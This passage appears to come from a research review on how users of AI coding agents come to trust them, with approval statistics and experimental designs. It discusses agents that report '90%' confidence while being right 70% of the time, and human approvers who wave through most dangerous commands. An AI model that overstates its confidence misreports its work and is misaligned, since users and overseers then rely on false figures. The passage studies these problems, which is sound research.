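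| Accepted code contributions | Core and peripheral developers | Different people, different tasks, no rejected work |

Differences between the users who stay and those who leave could produce the whole rise in automatic approval. Anthropic's curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, the other 80 approve actions by hand, and nobody switches. If ten of the first group and 15 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate among those who remain is 40%, twice the starting rate.

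Stable differences of this kind are plausible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that the autonomy they reported granting varied much more between developers than between types of work. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each, which is too few to follow most individuals over time.

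Better models also reduce the need for supervision. Among Anthropic's employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Even a user with no memory of earlier sessions would find fewer mistakes to correct. Anthropic argues that model capability cannot be the only cause of greater autonomy, because the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 to over 45 minutes instead of jumping with each new model. However, the product was also improving daily, and the trend covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

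The effect of changing tasks is harder to predict. Between February and August 2025, the share of employees' sessions spent on new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the average complexity rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 67% of actions in highly complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks, although harder tasks might be expected to need more human help. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, whatever the user thinks of the agent.

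Convenience and fatigue also affect whether users approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, reports that users approve 97% of those prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A low rejection rate for individual actions therefore does not mean that users accept everything the agent suggests.

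Anthropic also reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or learning could explain the decline. A tester who started with the Beta(1, 1) prior and saw 50 harmless requests would estimate about a 2% chance that the next was dangerous, and might reasonably stop reading closely. Neither explains most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

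Product settings can change approval rates even when users' trust stays the same. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. Later records of automatic approval will therefore partly reflect how many people kept the default.

### What usage records cannot yet show

Field evidence and the experiments agree most clearly that people's belief in a system can differ from their reliance on it. The drivers who reported the lowest trust were among the most likely to keep using the scheduling tool. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Judged only by their approvals, these developers would seem much more trusting than they were.

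Many users also supervise less closely as they gain experience, which matches the laboratory finding that most of Chen's AI agents did so with a teammate that was always right. But the usage records do not include users' estimates of an agent's accuracy, so they cannot be used to test the finding that reported beliefs move at about half the Bayesian rate. They also do not show how the same user's approvals change after a known failure. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions out of habit, so this result does not necessarily mean that bad news increases trust.

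Long experience does not guarantee accurate beliefs. Wu and colleagues cite research in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer.

The largest gap concerns overconfidence. To see whether users learn that an agent is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, a researcher needs to know the confidence the user saw, the true outcome, and what the user did on the same task. The gig-driver study came closest because it recorded both forecasts and earnings, but its forecasts were amounts of money rather than probabilities of being right. Anthropic's usage figures do not measure stated confidence. The nearest equivalent is how often Claude Code stops to ask a question, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that these stops may not come at the right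 moments. Its figures do not show whether the agent was right more often when it continued without asking, or whether users learned to adjust how they checked its work based on whether it asked.

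## Data and study designs that would measure learned trust

The table lists the fields a study of learned trust should record for each exchange and the rival explanation each field helps rule out.

| Field | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| User, under a stable anonymous label | Trusting users stayed and sceptical ones left |
| Agent version, including its prompt and tools | The agent improved |
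| Task type and difficulty | The tasks became easier |
| Stated confidence, as the user saw it | The agent's reports changed, and the user read them as before |
| User's own confidence | The user became better or worse at the work |
| User's belief about the agent | Reliance changed because of cost or habit |
| Reliance or checking | Belief changed without affecting behaviour |
| True outcome, from an independent test | The user counted failures as successes |
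| Whether and when the user saw the outcome | The user had nothing to learn from |

The programmer should give her own confidence before she sees the agent's, because the agent's figure might influence hers. After seeing the agent's report but before learning the outcome, she should estimate how likely the agent is to be right. The researcher should also log the agent's fee and the time the job would take by hand, because both affect the programmer's threshold for delegating.

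### What public datasets already hold

No public dataset in the next table holds the whole record. The laboratory datasets have reliable outcomes, but each lacks either the AI's stated confidence or a trial-by-trial measure of the participant's belief about the AI. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reports more than 30,000 interactions in the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published. Each includes a person's answer before and after the AI's advice, on a scale from −1 (certain and wrong) to 1 (certain and right). *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) reuses data from other experiments, including speed-dating predictions by 1,169 people and endoscopists' diagnoses with confidence levels for both doctor and AI.

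*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 real-world sessions with coding agents, collected from developers who agreed to public logging. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers agents that run in the cloud and links each session's full log to the user and to the resulting pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

| Dataset | AI's stated confidence | Belief about the AI | Reliance | Outcome | Did the user see it? |
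|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Yes | No | Judgement and bet | Known | Always |
| Biswas and colleagues | No | After every trial | Delegation | Known | Always |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Yes | No | Change of answer | Known | Never |
| Jones and colleagues | No | Survey at the end | Change of answer | Known | Depends on group |
| Baumann and colleagues | Only in the agent's wording | No | Pushback, interruptions, code kept | Rated by a language model | Not recorded |
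| *AgentLogs* | Only in the agent's wording | No | Handling of the pull request | Inferred from the pull request | Not recorded |

A researcher could search the coding logs for phrases such as "this should work now" and treat them as stated confidence. Outcomes are harder to recover because failed sessions may be missing from the data. A language model gave the sessions in *SWE-chat* an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 65.9 if abandoned failures missing from the dataset made up 10% of all sessions. *AgentLogs* also criticises the sample as biased towards success, because developers have to install a tool and commit its records.

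Researchers who combine these sources should check for overlap, because 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* come from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. The other 14,789 are chat histories exported by a different tool, SpecStory.

### Identical messages after different histories

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of trust model is to give people different histories with an agent and then the same message. For example, two groups of programmers could each see 30 fixes, all reported at 90% confidence, with 27 working in the first group and 21 in the second. Both groups would then get the same new task and the same proposed fix, again reported at 90%. Under a single-turn model, the two groups should rely on the fix equally. A learner who starts from Beta(1, 1) and counts outcomes would put the fix's chance of working at 88% after the first history and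 69% after the second. With a threshold of 80%, only the first group should delegate.

Jones and colleagues have run a version of this test without stated confidence. Instead of a conversation, some of their 420 participants received one-line hints from "an experimental AI assistant", each naming an answer. The first four hints were either all correct or all incorrect. The fifth always contradicted the correct answer that the participant had been most sure of.

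| | After four right hints | After four wrong hints |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the fifth hint, with feedback on earlier answers | 25% | 6% |
| Adopted the fifth hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The message had the same form in every group, so the difference in the first row is evidence against a single-turn model. The second row is consistent with a single-turn model, but also with a reputation model in which people had no outcomes to learn from. The conversations in the same study are a less clean test because the language model had access to its earlier exchanges with the participant and could adapt its arguments.

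The two histories should end with the same few outcomes, or a difference between the groups could reflect a reaction to the latest failure rather than a judgement of the whole record. The researcher should also hide the outcomes of the test messages so that the groups do not keep learning during the test. Programmers who have seen nine failures may conclude that the tasks are hard rather than that this agent is overconfident. To find out, the researcher can attribute some test messages to a second, unfamiliar agent. If reliance on that agent falls just as far, the programmers have learned about the tasks or about AI in general. When the listener is itself a language model, the researcher can also delete its history, as in Chen's baseline without memory.

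### Varying accuracy and calibration separately

In the test above, the agent with the worse record is both less accurate and more overconfident, so the test can't separate the effects of accuracy and overconfidence. Li and Steyvers avoided this problem by holding accuracy at 50% while they changed the AI's confidence. Biswas and colleagues varied accuracy but didn't display the AI's confidence. A full design would vary accuracy and confidence independently. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin found that stated confidence affects whether people believe an answer, but that observed accuracy has a stronger effect on whether they accept it.

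The next table lists four agents for such a design. Each reports a lower and a higher confidence level equally often, and its success rates at the two levels are 20 points apart. The last three columns give the estimate each kind of user would eventually form on seeing the higher level.

| Agent | Reports | Success rates | Takes reports at face value | Counts successes only | Learns what each report means |
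|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accurate, calibrated | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% accurate, overconfident | 55%, 75% | 40%, 60% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 65% accurate, calibrated | 55%, 75% | 55%, 75% | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 65% accurate, overconfident | 70%, 90% | 55%, 75% | 90% | 65% | 75% |

The two middle agents make the same reports, so comparing them repeats the identical-message test. People who apply any fixed rule, including subtracting 15 points from every report, would rely on both equally. Comparing agents of equal accuracy shows whether overconfidence itself affects trust after people have had time to correct for it. The design needs two levels of confidence to distinguish people who count successes from people who learn what each report means.

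These differences are so small that, by the earlier method, even an ideal learner who used the outcomes at both levels would need about 60 tasks to tell the two middle agents apart at odds of 20 to 1. A hundred tasks per person would be a sensible minimum.

### Changing the agent midway

Changing the agent's stated confidence partway through a study can reveal what a user has learned. Suppose the agent says "90%" and is right 70% of the time for 50 tasks. Researchers then replace it with an equally accurate version that says "60%". A user who takes reports at face value will estimate a 60% chance that the new version is right. One who learned to subtract 20 points will estimate 40%, and one who only counted successes will still estimate 70%. Before the change, the last two would both have estimated 70%.

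The study should include changes for the better and for the worse, because people may respond to them differently. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* describes a repeated investment game in which one partner began by returning a lot of money and another by returning little, and both then moved to a medium rate. Participants invested more in the partner who improved but did not invest less in the one who got worse. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that trust recovered slowly after a short run of confident errors, but their AI returned to its old behaviour. Neither result shows how people respond when an AI's confidence changes permanently.

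The study should tell a random half of the users about the new version when it arrives. If only those users drop their old correction, the others probably failed to notice the change rather than refused to adapt. Another group should keep the original agent throughout, because tiredness or practice could also change behaviour after 50 tasks.

### Varying who sees which outcomes

A study can keep the agent and tasks the same and vary whether each group sees every outcome, only the outcomes of tasks it delegates, a random half of outcomes, or none. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants who had to choose between an adviser who often agreed with them and a more accurate one chose the agreeable adviser 51% of the time without feedback and 17% with it. The groups had only about 30 people each, but the difference was very large.

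Users who see outcomes only when they delegate have less evidence, and they also choose which evidence to get. A researcher can separate these effects by pairing each user with someone who sees the same outcomes but did not choose them. If both end up equally pessimistic about a good agent, the missing evidence is enough to explain their pessimism. If the user who chose is more pessimistic, she may also be defending her decision to stop delegating to the agent.

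Selective feedback misleads the researcher as well as the user. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes it as seeing outcomes only where an earlier human decision allowed it. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 100 bug-fixing tasks. A programmer delegates the 60 that look easy, and 48 of those fixes work. The agent would also have succeeded on 22 of the 40 she keeps for herself. The researcher therefore observes an 80% success rate, although the agent's rate across all 100 tasks is 70%.

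Collecting more of the same data would not help. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when an automatic score affects which cases are checked, a simple average of the checked cases can stay wrong however many there are. Researchers can correct for this statistically only if they know why each outcome was visible. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated the problem for a medical prediction model and found that weighting by the recorded feature alone made no difference. Predictions improved only when the weights also accounted for another factor.

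The more dependable remedy is to reveal some of the missing outcomes at random:

1. The agent attempts the tasks that the programmer has kept, out of her sight.
2. The system picks a quarter of these attempts at random and tests them.
3. The log records the probability with which it picked each one.
4. The analysis divides each revealed outcome by that probability, so here each one counts four times.

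On average, the ten tested attempts include 5.5 successes, which count as 22 after weighting. Adding the 48 visible successes gives 70 in 100, the true rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 53.5 out of 70, or 76%. The weighted estimate from these 70 outcomes is only about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 45. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a commercial content-checking system that uses a similar method. It audits some of the items it has passed automatically, weights them by their recorded audit probabilities and limits the most extreme weights.

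Every kind of task must have some chance of being selected. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) points out that weighting cannot recover cases that users would never report, so those cases need direct audits.

The researcher must then decide whether to show the programmer the revealed outcomes. If they stay hidden, the researcher can use them to assess the agent without affecting her trust. Showing them to a random half of users also tests whether a few extra outcomes bring people back to a good agent they have abandoned.

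### Randomising confidence displays in a product

Companies often run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports A/B tests of the coding agent OpenHands that varied its underlying model, planning and memory. The tests covered 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people who had agreed to data collection. Changing the model moved user satisfaction by 6 to 8 percentage points, and the other changes moved it by less than 3.

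A trial of learned trust could randomise how the product displays confidence. For the programmer's agent, one group would see the agent's own "90%", another would see "70%", corrected using past outcomes, and a third would see no figure. Each user should keep the same display for weeks, because users could not learn what a display meant if it changed every session. Colleagues who discuss the agent with each other should get the same display, so it may be better to randomise whole teams.

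After perhaps 60 tasks, all three groups would switch to the corrected figure. This would run the identical-message test in ordinary work, because the groups would see the same "70%" after different experiences. Users who had learned to discount "90%" might also discount the new figure, reading "70%" as 50%. A notice explaining the new display might prevent that, and the company could test this by showing the notice to a random half of each group.

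The OpenHands study also shows why such a trial would need extra measurement. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and most people appeared once, so the study could not track their learning. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings, then used the sessions with real ratings to correct its average error. This narrowed the uncertainty in their comparisons by nearly 40%, about as much as having 2.8 times as many ratings. The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, but the rated ones contained more user messages. A trial that tested a random sample of the agent's work could use the same method more safely, and it would measure correctness rather than satisfaction.

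### Consent and the harm of false confidence

Universities generally require an ethics board to approve experiments on people. Companies do not have to meet the same standard for A/B tests, and few submit them for ethical review. But approval alone is not enough. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes University of Zurich researchers who spent months posting AI-written arguments in a Reddit forum to test how persuasive they were. The researchers said a university ethics committee had approved the work, but the forum's moderators called it psychological manipulation, and Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands.

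Telling people exactly what a trial varies could change the behaviour it is meant to measure, since users who know that researchers are studying their trust may check the agent's answers more. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, which would be explained afterwards, and in the debriefing they listed every question with its correct answer. A product trial could similarly ask users to accept that confidence displays will vary, let them opt out, and tell them at the end what they saw.

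Inflated confidence also harms users directly. At the earlier prices, the programmer nets 70 by doing a repair herself and an average of 60 by delegating it to an agent that is right 70% of the time. If a false "90%" persuades her to delegate 40 repairs, she earns 400 less than she would by doing them herself and gets about 12 faulty fixes. Researchers can limit made-up confidence figures to laboratory tasks with nothing at stake. In a product, they can compare the existing display with a corrected one, so that no user sees a figure worse than the one already in use. If early results show that the existing display causes losses, the company should stop the trial and correct the display for everyone.

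### How many outcomes a study needs

To estimate an agent's accuracy at one confidence level to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

observed outcomes, where *p* is the true accuracy. For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of 10 points, this is 3.84 × 0.21/0.01, or about 81. If people see only half of the outcomes, they need about 162 exchanges at that level. If the agent also reports that level on only a third of tasks, the total is 486 tasks.

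| Outcomes seen at one level | Margin around 70% | Exchanges at that level if half are seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points | 20 |
| 30 | ±16 points | 60 |
| 60 | ±12 points | 120 |
| 81 | ±10 points | 162 |
| 323 | ±5 points | 646 |

These figures depend on the visible half being random. If outcomes were visible only for delegated tasks, this would add a bias that a larger sample does not remove.

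Most of the experiments on learning gave each person between 10 and 60 trials. Even if every trial had the same stated confidence and visible feedback, no participant could have estimated the AI's accuracy to within 10 percentage points by counting its correct answers. Li and Steyvers' participants did well in 50 trials because they needed only a rough idea of the cut-off. Short studies can therefore show that people's trust moves in the right direction when the error is large, but not whether people would learn to correct a 10-point error or where their beliefs would settle.

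Studies should compare a participant's belief with the truth and also with what an ideal learner would believe after the same outcomes, as Biswas and colleagues did. A participant who has seen an agent succeed seven times in ten may reasonably estimate its accuracy at 80%, even if the agent is right 70% of the time and the estimate is therefore 10 points too high.

A study with 1,000 participants and ten trials each could measure the average belief after the tenth trial very precisely, but it would have no data on the hundredth. Adding participants lets a study detect smaller differences between groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 25% and 6% in Jones's hint experiment, each group needs about 53 people. A gap between 60% and 50% would take about 385 per group. Several decisions from the same person add less information than the same number from different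 people. If 200 people make ten decisions each and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the 2,000 decisions provide about as much information as 540 independent ones.

In the field, researchers can pool many users' outcomes to measure how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, provided the outcomes come from the same version of the agent and the same type of work. Each user still has to learn from the outcomes she sees herself. A programmer who gets five reports of "90%" each working day and checks half of them would need more than six weeks to see 81 outcomes, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

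### Belief reports, bets and costly checks

The most direct way to measure belief is to ask for a probability, for example by asking "Of 100 fixes reported at this confidence, how many would work?" But people round their answers and often leave them unchanged, as in two thirds of Biswas's trials. Answering may also make them think harder about the agent. To test for this, a researcher can ask on a random fifth of tasks and check whether people behave differently on those. Paying people by the Brier score gives them a reason to report small changes.

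Bets give people a stake in their answer, but they also reflect how cautious people are. Dhuliawala and colleagues add that people normally consult an AI to find something out, and money replaces that reason. Choices between lotteries partly avoid the problem with caution. The programmer could choose between winning $5 if the agent's fix works and a known chance of winning $5. If she chooses the fix over a 60% chance but an 80% chance over the fix, she thinks the fix is between 60% and 80% likely to work, whatever her attitude to risk. These choices take more explaining than a simple bet, and making several per task would interrupt ordinary work.

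Paid checks are closer to what users do anyway. If a check costs 10 and finds any fault, and an unnoticed fault costs 100, the programmer should check whenever she thinks the agent is less than 90% likely to be right. She would check at both 85% and 70%, so her checks would not reveal a fall from one to the other. Randomly varying the price of a check would show where her belief lies. Checking can also reflect habit or poor judgement about the value of information. In Chu and Huang's benchmark, all but one of the unnecessary tests that models bought were of the partner that was going to stay the same. Each check also reveals an outcome, so the measure changes what the user learns.

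Studies of AI advice commonly measure how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists both measures, along with over-reliance and under-reliance, which usually mean accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. These last two measures can make good decisions look bad. If a programmer rightly delegates every task to an agent with 70% accuracy because her own labour is expensive, she would be counted as over-relying on 30% of tasks. A better standard would compare her decisions with the best ones she could have made with the information she had.

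Because no single measure of learned trust is enough, a long study could record reliance on every task, ask participants for their beliefs on some tasks, and vary the price of checking. The result would then depend less on the errors in any one measure.

### Comparing models of trust

A flexible model can fit past choices well without describing how people learn. Li and Steyvers fitted six parameters per person to 50 choices, so a fairer test is to predict choices not used in the fitting. Dhuliawala and colleagues did this by holding out 20% of their users. Their recurrent network predicted those users' bets with an average error of 1.8¢, compared with 3.2¢ for a model that always predicted the same bet.

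A single-turn model should include a separate starting level of trust for each person, because a person's history also shows how much she usually bets. Otherwise the reputation model could have an advantage merely because its data identify cautious people. The starting levels can be fitted to each person's first few choices, before different histories could have much effect, and the models can be tested on later choices. A suitable score is the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the person's choice, because it penalises predictions that are too confident or not confident enough.

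Before collecting data, the researcher should also simulate people who follow each candidate rule, with known learning rates, on the planned tasks. If fitting the rules to these simulated choices does not recover the right rule and roughly the right rates, fitting them to real data will not reliably show how people learn either. Biswas and colleagues ran this check on their ten-trial records, simulating 25 records for each of seven rules. Fitting identified the right rule in 60% of the records for people who never change their belief, 48% for those who wait until the evidence passes a threshold, 40% for those who respond differently to successes and failures, and only 4% to 16% for each of the other four rules. When the check fails, the researcher can lengthen the study, or choose tasks on which the rules disagree more, until the simulation succeeds.

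The hardest test for a model of learned trust is predicting how people will respond to a new agent. After people have enough experience with an agent that says "90%" and is right 70% of the time, a reputation model and a rule that always subtracts 20 points make almost the same predictions. Their predictions differ when the same people meet an underconfident agent. The fixed rule predicts that people will keep subtracting, while the reputation model predicts that they will subtract less and then start adding. The researcher has to make these predictions without refitting either model. Li and Steyvers' model can't yet be tested this way, because its learning rates differ between versions of the AI and it doesn't specify which rates apply to a new one.
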